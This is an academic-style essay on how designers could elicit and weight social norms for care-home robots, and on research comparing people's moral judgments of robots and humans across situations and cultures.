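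The first method is free listing. The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant saw four of eight scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public bathroom and a vegetable harvest. Participants had up to 60 seconds per scene to type their answers. One group listed what one is "supposed to do here", and the other listed what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book".

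Participants listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. To see how far norms depend on context, the researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene, 80 of each in total. Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46%).

*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with a third group that listed permissions. It puts the share of unique prohibitions at 48.8%, which does not change the conclusion. On average, 37% of participants named each of the top ten prescriptions, compared with 27% for each of the top ten prohibitions.

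A replication with 120 people per type of norm checked whether participants were just typing whatever the picture made them think of. One group was asked for exactly those associations, and for the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions shared its content with the top ten associations. Another group listed what they would want to do in each scene, and their answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly different. The replication also asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", in case the word "not" had slowed people down, and participants still came up with fewer prohibitions.

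In free listing, people may leave out a norm they fully accept because they didn't think of it within the minute. The second method, norm detection, deals with this by asking people to recognise norms. Participants see a scene and 14 actions, one after another, and press a key to say whether each is, for example, something they are supposed to do there. Seven of the actions are "local", meaning that people in the first study often listed them for that scene. The other seven are "non-local" and come from the lists for other scenes.

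In the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues tested 100 people in this way. Participants accepted nearly all of the local prescriptions and about half of the non-local ones. They recognised local prescriptions quickly, but they were slower with prohibitions and less able to tell local ones from non-local ones. The 2021 paper repeated the task with a larger group, of whom 322 remained after the researchers removed unusable data. The table gives the 2021 estimates of how often people said yes and how long they took to do so.

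| | Yes to local | Yes to non-local | Time for local yes | Time for non-local yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Malle and colleagues explain the pattern by the purpose of each kind of norm. Prescriptions tell people what to do, so it helps if they come to mind as soon as someone enters a place. Prohibitions matter only once a person is considering the forbidden act. A beach may need a rule about nudity, since some beaches allow it and others don't, but no beach needs its own rule against murder. If this explanation is right, participants already had the local prescriptions in mind when the question appeared but had to retrieve each prohibition from memory. It doesn't explain why local prohibitions took longer than non-local ones. The researchers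 suspect that this difference was a slight aberration, because a further replication, still under way at the time, showed equal times.

The two methods also correct each other. Free listing understates how much people agree, since 95% accepted local prescriptions that far fewer had thought to write down. People also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes, so norms are less specific to their context than free listing suggests.

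If designers relied on free listing to identify norms for a robot, they would miss many prohibitions. In the design that Malle and colleagues propose, the robot treats any action without a norm in a given context as irrelevant to that context, so it would treat these forbidden actions as neutral. Some of them would be things that no person would think of doing, such as reading out a resident's weight in the corridor. A safer procedure is to list everything the robot can do and ask people about each action in each context. This takes much longer, but it is feasible because a robot can perform only a limited number of actions.

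### Measuring how strong a norm is

A yes or no answer doesn't show how strongly people demand something. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle (2020) tested whether English speakers agree on the strength of the words they use for norms. In the first of four studies, participants ranked 23 terms, either from most to least prescribed or from most to least prohibited. In the second, other participants rated a similar set of terms with numbers. The two studies produced almost the same average order, with a correlation of 0.98 for both prescriptions and prohibitions.

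In the last study, people imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they had just joined. They rated, for example, how strongly the community tries to stop its members from doing something this person calls "barred", on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle used the answers of 190 people to pick five terms on each side that were clearly distinct in both rankings and ratings.

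| Prescription | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.36 | Frowned upon | 4.25 |
| Encouraged | 6.31 | Objectionable | 5.89 |
| Called for | 7.31 | Unacceptable | 7.31 |
| Expected | 8.87 | Barred | 9.47 |
| Required | 10.30 | Forbidden | 10.58 |

People can use these words without any training, which makes them convenient for a survey in a care home. But the numbers may only rank the terms. The steps from "suggested" to "encouraged" and from "encouraged" to "called for" are both about one point, but Malle leaves open whether they are really equal. He also doesn't know whether an "unacceptable" harm is worse than an "objectionable" one whatever the act. The studies were in English, so a home where people speak another language would need its own scale.

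### From answers to an entry in the robot's norm base

Malle and colleagues call the robot's initial collection of norms its "starting norm base". The example below shows how one entry might come about. All its numbers are invented except the ratings, which come from the table above.

A care home plans to use a robot to bring residents their tablets at lunch. The community is everyone who lives in, works in or regularly visits the home, and 50 of these people take part in the survey. The context is lunchtime in the dining room, with the robot bringing the tablets while other residents are at the table.

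Half of the participants list what the robot must not do there. Their answers include "don't say what the pills are for", "keep her medicines private" and "no announcing of tablets". Two staff members independently judge that these all mean "do not say aloud what the medicine is". Nine of the 25 gave such an answer (36%).

All 50 then do the detection task. Forty (80%) say the robot is not allowed to name the medicine in the dining room. Only six say so when the picture shows the resident alone in her own room, so the prohibition depends on the context. The researchers also ask whether most people in the home would object if the robot did it, and 38 of the 50 say yes, which is evidence of demand and not just of a shared preference.

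Next, the 40 people who recognised the prohibition choose a word for its strength. Four choose "frowned upon", eight "objectionable", sixteen "unacceptable", eight "barred" and four "forbidden". With Malle's ratings, the average is

(4 × 4.25 + 8 × 5.89 + 16 × 7.31 + 8 × 9.47 + 4 × 10.58) / 40 ≈ 7.48

Dividing by 11, the top of the scale, gives 0.68. Because the norm is a prohibition, its force is −0.68 on the scale from −1 to +1. This calculation assumes that the steps between the words are equal, and it leaves out the ten people who saw no prohibition. If they count as zeros, the force weakens to −0.54. The designers can store both values as a range.

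The remaining element is prevalence. Malle and colleagues define it as how many people follow a norm, but they estimate it from the share of people who say the norm applies. A survey of opinions can't show how many people comply. In the example, an observer therefore watches the staff hand out medicine 60 times. The staff name the medicine aloud 9 times, so they follow the norm against doing so 85% of the time, though they may be more careful than usual because someone is watching.

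| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Community | Residents, staff and regular visitors of the home |
| Context | Dining room at lunch, others at the table, robot bringing medicine |
| Action | Saying aloud what the medicine is |
| Type and force | Prohibition, −0.68 to −0.54 |
| Prevalence | 0.85 |

The home would repeat this for other actions and contexts. For a nurse-assistant robot, besides using surveys, Malle and his co-authors would consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people affected. They expect the resulting set of norms to be incomplete and want the robot to refine it by learning from feedback.

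### What these methods miss

The published experiments show that the methods work, but their results can't replace a local survey. Participants came from a single website, and in the 2021 version of the listing study their average age was 35. Their norms for a library may be a reasonable guide to other American libraries, but they are weak evidence of what 85-year-olds expect at lunch. The care home would have to survey its own people, including residents who can't use a computer or who tire quickly. Small homes also have few people to ask, so each percentage would be uncertain.

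The choice of scenes probably also made the results look better than other scenes would have. Malle and colleagues used only public places, because shared norms were most likely there, and chose scenes that were familiar and easy to tell apart. A care home contains many private rooms and many contexts that look alike. Residents may sleep, wash, receive visitors or die in the same bedroom, and a photograph may not show which of these is happening. The norms in these contexts would probably overlap more than those of a beach and a boardroom, and people might find it harder to say which apply.

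People also fail to report norms that they notice only when somebody breaks them, so few would list how far to stand from a stranger. Watching people doesn't help much with prohibitions either. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that there is usually nothing to see when people comply with one.

One way to identify a norm is to break it on purpose. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students behave like polite lodgers in their own family homes. Their relatives were bewildered and often angry, which revealed expectations the family had never put into words. Doing this to care home residents would be unkind, but researchers could show them videos of a robot making mistakes and ask what the robot did wrong.

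The hardest problem is that people can be mistaken about what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported a well-known case among Princeton University students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. Students rated themselves as clearly less comfortable than the average student, although the two averages should be about the same if students judged each other accurately. A second study, which also asked about the students' friends, again found that students thought others were more comfortable than they were themselves.

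Students might have understated their own comfort because they didn't want to seem keen on heavy drinking. But the supposed norm appeared to affect them. In a third study, Prentice and Miller questioned students twice during one term. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. In a fourth study, students who thought their views were unusual felt more alienated from campus life, even though their views were common.

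A survey can't detect pluralistic ignorance if its only question is "What are you supposed to do here?", because everyone correctly reports what everyone else appears to expect. In a note to their chapter on norm networks, Malle and colleagues allow for a related case, in which a person holds and acts on an "illusory" norm that others neither follow nor expect anyone to follow. Pluralistic ignorance is harder to spot because the others often do follow the norm and may even enforce it.

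Bicchieri's separate questions can reveal the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the researchers in the care home also ask people whether they personally mind if the robot names the medicine at lunch. Only 12 of the 50 do, but 38 think that most others would object. The entry in the norm base would not change, because people still follow the rule and expect others to demand it. But a robot that followed the rule would give residents one more reason to believe that everyone else supports it.

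The home could instead tell people the survey result. Christine Schroeder and Prentice tried this in 1998 by having first-year students discuss in groups how students misjudge each other's views on drinking. Some months later, these students reported drinking less than others who had discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. In the care home, a norm that depended on the same kind of mistake might disappear once people saw the result, and the robot's entry for it would then be out of date.

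## Do people expect robots to follow the same norms as humans?

Malle and his co-authors showed people a picture of a library or a restaurant and asked what a person there is supposed to do. Designers could use the answers for robots unchanged if people expected the same of a robot as of a human in the same role. For example, a robot that took over part of a nurse's job in a care home could then follow the written and unwritten rules the home already has for its nurses.

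A well-known finding seems to support this shortcut. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon are usually cited for the claim that "computers are social actors", which *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tendency to apply human social expectations, norms and standards to machines spontaneously. People are polite to virtual assistants and service robots and take turns with them, sometimes without being aware of it, according to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025). They also guess what a robot knows as they would with a person. In an experiment cited in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), people expected a Chinese robot to recognise landmarks in Hong Kong better than landmarks in New York.

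People apply some human norms to machines, but they may not apply all of them, or demand compliance as strongly as they do from humans. Someone who says "please" to a robot may still think it has no right to tell her what to do. To test this, researchers describe the same behavior by a human and by a robot and compare people's judgments.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported what they described as the first comparison of this kind. They ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total, using versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and a human or robot at the switch can divert it to another track, where it will kill one. The agent either diverts the trolley or does nothing. The researchers asked participants whether the act was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the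 agent deserved. Judgments of wrongness and blame can differ, because a person in a dilemma might do something wrong whatever she chooses and still not deserve blame.

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | People generally thought the sacrifice permissible | People expected the sacrifice more strongly |
| Wrongness of the sacrifice | Higher | Lower |
| Blame | More for the sacrifice than for doing nothing | More than the human for doing nothing |

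A robot that learned from the way people blame one another would leave the switch alone, and people would then blame it for that.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three further studies from the same laboratory that found the same pattern. In a dilemma with four lives on one side and one on the other, people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Malle's group in which the agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot with wheels and arms, or an AI in a box. People judged the actions of all four equally wrong. They blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human, but they blamed the less human-looking machines more for failing to save the larger number. The category "robot" is therefore too broad for general claims about what people expect.

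In 2021, Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan for a robot that is reluctant to intervene. This makes it less likely that American culture alone explains the earlier findings. But two rich industrial countries are a narrow sample, and people in each could blame the robot in similar ways for different reasons.

One explanation of the asymmetry is that people hold robots to a different norm, under which they should save as many lives as possible. Another is that the norm is the same but people accept fewer excuses from a robot. Malle, Scheutz and Stuti Thapa Magar suggested something like the second after a study of a missile strike, in which a human, an autonomous drone or an AI controlling a drone made the decision. Participants judged the same decision equally wrong whoever made it. The researchers thought that people blame robots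 more for certain decisions with harmful consequences because they don't grant robots the same moral justifications as humans. For example, people have some understanding for a man who can't bring himself to kill a stranger, but may have none for a robot that makes the same choice.

There is also evidence against the first explanation. In a trolley dilemma, the agent can save the larger number only by acting, and can avoid sacrificing anyone only by doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which doing nothing was not an option. The agent had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who were to blame for it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim, even though rescuing the other two would have saved more lives. A web survey with about 19,000 respondents found the same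 pattern. People who seemed to want robots to maximise the number of survivors may partly have wanted them to act.

People also may not want a robot to make moral decisions at all. In the nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people resist letting machines make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. This doesn't contradict the trolley results, because participants in those experiments read about a robot that already had to choose and weren't asked whether a robot should be in that position.

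### Blame in more ordinary cases

Few robots will ever face a runaway trolley, so how people judge a robot that does ordinary harm matters more. Stuart and Kneer tested this with a story about Jarvis, who manages the fields of a potato farm and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the side effect or did not. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each of the 513 participants in the analysis read one of the twelve resulting versions.

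The type of agent had no significant effect on how wrong people thought the action was, but Jarvis's knowledge did. The type of agent had a small effect on blame, with a partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.038, compared with 0.219 for knowledge. People blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome, and the difference in the fourth was not significant. They blamed the company about as much as the human.

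The robot received the least blame when people had fallen ill, less even than a robot whose fertiliser had done no harm. This reverses the usual pattern for humans, and Stuart and Kneer call it the inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. The effect needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it, because each version had only about 43 readers and the difference between the two outcomes was barely significant for the robot that knew and not significant for the one that didn't. If the effect is real, a robot that learns from blame would get the mildest feedback for the worst results.

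Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. Participants could agree that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in inverted commas), had information about it or was aware of it. They did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot. This result challenges the explanation that people are only speaking loosely when they blame robots.

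Other experiments point in different directions. Most of the cases below come from Stuart and Kneer's review of earlier work.

| Case | Who received more blame or fault |
|---|---|
| Trolley dilemma, agent does nothing | The machine |
| Trolley dilemma, agent sacrifices one person | The human |
| Parole decision based on racist assumptions | Neither |
| Road accident | The machine |
| Events taken from the news, such as a Twitter bot posting hate speech | The human |
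| Polluted groundwater | The human, slightly |

In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who kept it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. When everyone agrees on what the agent should have done, blame seems to depend mostly on whether the agent did it. The trolley dilemma is different because two norms conflict, and people have to decide which reasons to accept from the agent. Road accidents don't fit this account, because the norm against hitting people is clear but the AI driver was still judged more harshly. This gap grows with the amount of harm, and the researcher who found this suspected that people identify with a human driver and forgive him a little.

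One fairly stable result of these experiments is that people's judgments about which acts are wrong differ less between humans and robots than their judgments about how much blame the agent deserves. Designers can therefore reasonably start by copying human prohibitions, at least for clear cases such as poisoning the water supply. It is much less safe to assume that people will accept a robot's excuses, or that they will want a robot to hold back where they would forgive a person for doing so.

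### Expectations that depend on the relationship

The potato farm and trolley examples both involve strangers, but a social robot mostly interacts with people it meets repeatedly, and the norms for those interactions depend on the relationship between them. Earp and colleagues describe this with a model of relational norms, the expectations that come with a type of relationship, such as teacher and student. Their model includes four functions that a relationship can serve.

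| Function | What it asks of people | Where people typically expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Help according to need, without expecting a particular return | Parent and child, close friends |
| Transaction | Keep track of benefits and return them in fair proportion | Customer and seller |
| Hierarchy | Lead well and follow good leadership when authority is unequal | Boss and employee |
| Mating | Find and keep a sexual partner | Romantic partners |

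Each relationship has its own profile, which describes how strongly it requires or forbids each function, if it does either, much like the force of a norm on Malle's scale. The relationship between boss and employee combines transaction and hierarchy and excludes mating. The relationship between a parent and a young child combines care and hierarchy, and the duty to care falls mainly on the parent. The same omission can therefore be wrong in one relationship and unremarkable in another. People judge a parent harshly for not feeding a hungry child, but they judge a restaurant owner much less harshly for not feeding someone who can't pay. When Earp and his co-authors measured these profiles in the United States, the profiles predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

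The model matters for machines because a machine can fill almost any of these roles. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who writes that she is lonely and depressed, and a chatbot that replies that it can't discuss her personal life and changes the subject. This would be a serious failure in a program that screens people for mental health problems but a sensible limit in a maths tutor, so no single rule for how machines should answer covers both.

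People might still expect different things from a machine than from a human in the same role. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested this with 432 American adults. They described seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, the pair was either two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. Participants rated how much each party should or should not act in line with each of the four functions.

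Participants tended to resist care and mating norms when one partner was an AI. The other clear difference was that, in nearly all the relationships, they wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even where a human in the AI's place would normally be in charge. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher.

The two sets of norms overlapped in places. The researchers compared ratings using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, because people rejected such romance whether or not the teacher was an AI, and 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was significant. No function had norms that matched across all relationships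 or diverged across all of them, and no relationship had norms that matched or diverged on every function. A designer therefore could not correct for the difference with a single adjustment such as "like a human, but more obedient".

The result on hierarchy is probably the most useful for care robots. Nurses have some authority over residents, and a robot that copied their manner might firmly tell a resident to sit down and take her tablets. If people feel about a care robot as these participants felt about an AI teacher, they would object to this from the robot but accept it from the nurse. The result on care is harder to apply because it describes an overall trend, which doesn't separate objections to an AI looking after a human from objections to a human being expected to look after an AI. Expecting a human to look after an AI seems odd because, on most accounts, an AI has no welfare to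 look after.

### Young children's judgments

Children might show what people expect of robots before they have had years to form opinions, many of them from films. Zeng and colleagues tested preschoolers in Changsha, China, 36 in a study on conventions and 38 others in a study on morality. Their average age was between five and six. The children first heard about humans and robots who behaved well or badly. In the study on conventions, those who behaved badly cut in line or made a mess. In the study on morality, they hurt people, for example by throwing objects at them.

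The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more of these characters, with others on a side road. They decided whether to press a switch that would turn the vehicle, and used a scale of seven faces to rate how appropriate their decision was. The robots and humans in this study are the possible victims, and the child makes the decision.

Behaviour mattered far more to the children than whether a character was human. When turning the vehicle would save well-behaved characters, they turned it almost every time, for robots as well as humans. In the study on conventions, their ratings did not differ between humans and robots. In the study on morality, they rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot, though both average ratings were low (about 2.1 and 1.8 out of 7). For well-behaved characters, it made no difference whether they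 were human.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that children treat a robot as an equal participant in conventions but give humans extra protection when someone may get hurt, though the evidence for this is weak. The idea is plausible, since anyone can stand in a queue but only some beings can suffer. But when the researchers compared their two studies directly, the contrast was not statistically significant, and they call it only suggestive. They also did not ask the children whether robots feel pain. In the study on conventions, the children had to decide who gets run over, which is a question of harm. The study therefore offers some evidence about whom children want to protect, but finding out whether they think a robot ought to queue would require an experiment in which they judge a robot's behaviour in a queue.

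### Imagined robots and real ones

Almost all the evidence so far comes from studies that used written stories or pictures. Participants who read "robot" have to imagine one, and they will imagine different machines. The experiment with the humanoid robot and the AI in a box shows that the kind of machine affects how people assign blame. In the potato story, the robot has a human name, is a "he" and takes "his own decisions", which may lead readers to imagine something from science fiction. Stuart and Kneer raise this possibility and propose describing the machine in more detail. The superintelligent AI in the Oxford survey is even less like a robot that carries tablets down a corridor, and its respondents may insist on human authority because they fear a superintelligence.

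Two experiments with real robots give conflicting answers. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* covers one in which 40 students did a scavenger hunt with a robot called Robovie. The robot gave a false count of the items they had found, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. On average, they held it less morally accountable than a human but more than a vending machine. About 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable, which is close to the 60 to 70% who felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent in several of Malle's experiments with written stories.

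In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. People in their online studies were more willing to punish a robot than participants in their laboratory, who were willing neither to blame nor to punish it. Losing money to a robot that lies to you in person may provoke more anger than whatever the robot did in Lee and colleagues' laboratory, and the two robots also differed. Two such experiments are too few to show which of these differences mattered. But a survey taken before a robot arrives could clearly overestimate or underestimate how strongly people will react to it.

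Expectations may also change with time. None of these experiments retested the same people after they had lived or worked with a robot for some months. Malle's first participants answered in 2015, before most people had had a long conversation with a machine. People who are now used to chatbots might blame machines more, because the machines seem to understand, or less, because they have seen how often machines get things wrong. A care home that asks residents what they expect of a robot before it arrives would have good reason to ask them again a year later.

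### Do different expectations justify different conduct?

Even if residents expect something different from the robot than from the nurse, that doesn't mean the robot should behave differently. Earp and colleagues say that their model describes people's expectations and does not show that these are desirable or correct. People could be wrong to expect a robot to put up with abuse, or to report everything it hears to the management.

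Still, people's expectations can change what a robot ought to do, because people act on them. If everyone on a corridor assumes that the robot will call for help when a resident falls, they may not call for help themselves. A robot that stays passive then does more damage than a passive passer-by. Here the robot adapts to people's reliance on it while following the same principle of preventing harm.

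Expectations often have reasons behind them, which designers can examine separately. A nurse needs breaks and a robot does not, so a norm that protects carers from being called at all hours has no point for a robot. The expectation that a robot should not order residents about does have a good reason behind it. When a nurse insists that a resident take her tablets, she can look at the resident, notice that something is wrong and answer for the decision afterwards. A robot can do little of this, so it should remind residents to take their tablets rather than order them to, even if a survey found that they didn't mind being ordered.

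The expectation that robots should sacrifice one person to save several is harder to defend. In the stories, the robot knows exactly how many people will die on each track. A real robot could be mistaken, and a robot that kills someone because of a misreading is worse than one that does nothing. The preference also depends on the type of dilemma, as the rescue experiments showed. Malle and his co-authors suspect that the asymmetry arises because people would forgive a human for doing nothing, but not a robot. If so, it reflects how people judge the two afterwards and is no guide to how either should act, and the right choice at the switch could be the same for both.

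Some philosophers think people's blame should carry no weight here, because it is a mistake to blame a robot. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots fails the rational conditions for blame and is morally wrong. Stuart and Kneer leave open whether such blame is correct, but reply that even a mistaken practice will gain moral and legal significance if it becomes widespread, and that designers need to know how people will react regardless.

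This reply is right that research is needed, but the spread of the practice could also be the problem. In one study by Meier and colleagues, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether human or machine. Blaming a robot could therefore reduce the blame placed on the manufacturer or on the manager who left it alone with the residents at night. If people judge humanoid robots more like humans, the choice of body affects who is held responsible for an accident.

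In the care home, the researchers would have to ask each question twice, once about a nurse and once about the robot, and ask people for their reasons wherever the answers differ. The norm base can have separate entries for "nurse brings medicine" and "robot brings medicine" because the agent's role is part of the context. The designers need people's reasons to decide whether the robot entry should guide the robot or whether the residents have misjudged what it can do.

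## How much do norms and reactions to robots differ between cultures?

A care home can survey its own residents, but a company that sells the same robot in forty countries can't survey every home before delivery. The company could instead give each robot a set of norms for its country, such as Japan or Mexico, and let it learn only the details of the household. Whether this would work depends on how much norms differ between countries, compared with how much they differ between situations and between people in the same country.

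### Tight and loose cultures

The best-known comparison is of how strict cultures are in general. Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences between tight and loose cultures*, call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates deviance. Catt (2011), in *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*, describes the Gelfand team's survey of 6,823 people. Participants rated how appropriate 12 behaviors, such as kissing, crying, arguing and eating, are in each of 15 settings, such as a bank, a library, a funeral and a bedroom.

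Gelfand and her colleagues connect tightness with threats that societies have faced, including high population density and scarce resources. A society under such pressure may need stricter rules to coordinate people.

A tightness score measures how strong a country's norms are overall, which corresponds roughly to the average force of the entries in a robot's norm base. A company could conclude from the score that mistakes will have worse consequences for its robot in a tight country, and make the robot ask for help more often there. But the company couldn't determine from the score which actions people will regard as mistakes.

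### The same concerns with different weights

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They paired ten of Gelfand's situations with twelve of her behaviours and three new ones (resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone). Participants rated the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

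The societies largely agreed on which combinations are more appropriate than others. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Eriksson and his colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad and wonders whether an everyday act is acceptable in a particular place will probably find that the answer is similar to the one at home.

People also agreed on why an act might be wrong. The researchers asked participants whether someone who disapproved of an act would mainly object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. When they split the societies into two halves according to their moral values, the halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

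The two halves differed in what Eriksson and colleagues call individualistic morality. Societies score high on it if people put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. In one question, for example, respondents judge what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Average appropriateness ratings were 0.28 higher for each additional point, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 points between these two countries on the six-point scale. However, societies with high scores were not more lenient about everything.

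| Concern | Example | Share of the variation in this concern that depends on the situation | Effect of more individualistic morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Kissing in a job interview | 9% | The concern counts for less |
| Inconsiderateness | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% | The concern counts for more |
| Lacking sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 79% | The concern counts for more |

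Eriksson and colleagues think societies differ because they give different moral weight to the same concerns, while the behaviour means much the same across societies. Similarly, the two care homes recognised the same norms about a missed dose but ranked them differently. The result also refines the idea of tightness, since a society can be loose about swearing and strict about noise.

Designers could also use the table to decide which judgments to program before a robot is delivered. They could settle most questions of vulgarity then, because whether an act is vulgar depends hardly at all on where it happens. But a robot in any country would have to judge on the spot whether an act is inconsiderate, because that depends heavily on the situation.

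Eriksson and colleagues also compared their ratings with those Gelfand's team had collected between 2000 and 2003. In the 22 societies of their main comparison, ratings changed little over the twenty years. Ratings for crying rose the most, by 0.56 points, and rose in every society. Listening to music on headphones also became more acceptable, while arguing and flirting became less so. The researchers had predicted that people would become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but they became less tolerant. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as inconsiderate because it offends others. Because the comparison covers only two points in time, it cannot show whether any of these changes was gradual or recent.

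The agreement between societies may not extend to the norms that matter most in care. The survey covered ten ordinary situations, such as being on a bus, in a park or at a party. Eriksson and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not study contexts in which authority or loyalty is at stake, and the dispute over who may hear about a mother's missed dose involves both. Societies differed considerably on the questions that set harm against loyalty or authority. The researchers also left out some of the most sensitive questions in places where answers might have differed most. Because of local ethics rules, they did not ask about kissing in Saudi Arabia, or about kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

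### Forty million choices about self-driving cars

In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website chose which of two groups to spare when a self-driving car could not avoid killing one of them. Ng and Kasneci (2026), who use the results to test language models in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, report that 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices.

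The two groups could differ in several ways at once, for example in number and in age. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each attribute separately. The "average marginal component effect" of youth is how much being young changes the probability that people spare a character, with the other attributes controlled for. The project's website converts these effects into scores for 117 countries:

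score = (effect in this country − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

The country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0.00. Japanese participants still preferred to save more people, but less strongly than participants in any other country on the list. All 117 countries favor sparing the larger group, the young and people of high status, but they differ in how strongly.

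A preference gradient is the ordering of countries by the strength of such a preference. The scores preserve this order and the relative distances between countries, but they don't show how large the differences are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect of numbers was 0.40 in the weakest country, 0.60 in the strongest and 0.536 in a third. The third country would score 0.68. It would get the same score if the effects were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.5036, even though the countries would then hardly differ. A designer would therefore be wrong to read 0.68 as "cares about numbers" and 0.00 as "doesn't", because 0.00 only marks the country where the effect is weakest.

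The participants were also volunteers who came across the website, and they were judging a car crash. Ng and Kasneci apply the three preferences to robots that must choose whom to help first. In one scenario, a chief executive and a homeless patient both need the same rehabilitation session. Ng and Kasneci stress that the data describe average tendencies and are not a standard of right conduct. The warning matters here because a robot that copied the preference for high-status people would serve the chief executive first in every country on the list, though more reliably in some countries than in others.

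### What people think of robots

Cultures could agree about how people should behave and still react differently to robots. Japan is the usual example. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, mention the common assumption that Japanese people accept and care about robots more than others do because of Japan's history of animism and the Buddhist belief that objects can have souls. Some evidence fits this assumption. Japanese pictures often show humans and robots as partners, whereas Western ones tend to show them as strangers or opponents, and more people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can feel emotions.

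Attitude surveys often contradict the assumption that East Asians view robots more positively. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* (Louie, Björling and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey by Christoph Bartneck's team of Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants, in which the Japanese were significantly more worried about the harm robots might do to society. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies which concluded that people in Japan and Korea have more contact with robots but see them less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France. One possible reason is that people who know real robots expect less of them.

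Findings about Korean attitudes to robots vary with the question asked. In a survey of students in Japan, Korea and the United States, the Koreans had more negative attitudes to the social influence of robots. But in a comparison of parents in Japan, Korea and Spain, Korean parents objected least to robots as tutors. In a third study, Chinese and Korean participants found sociable robots more likeable and trustworthy than Germans did, and the Germans preferred to use robots as tools. These findings can all be true, because students and parents are different groups and "social influence" sounds more threatening than "tutor", but they don't show a single Korean attitude that a company could program into a robot.

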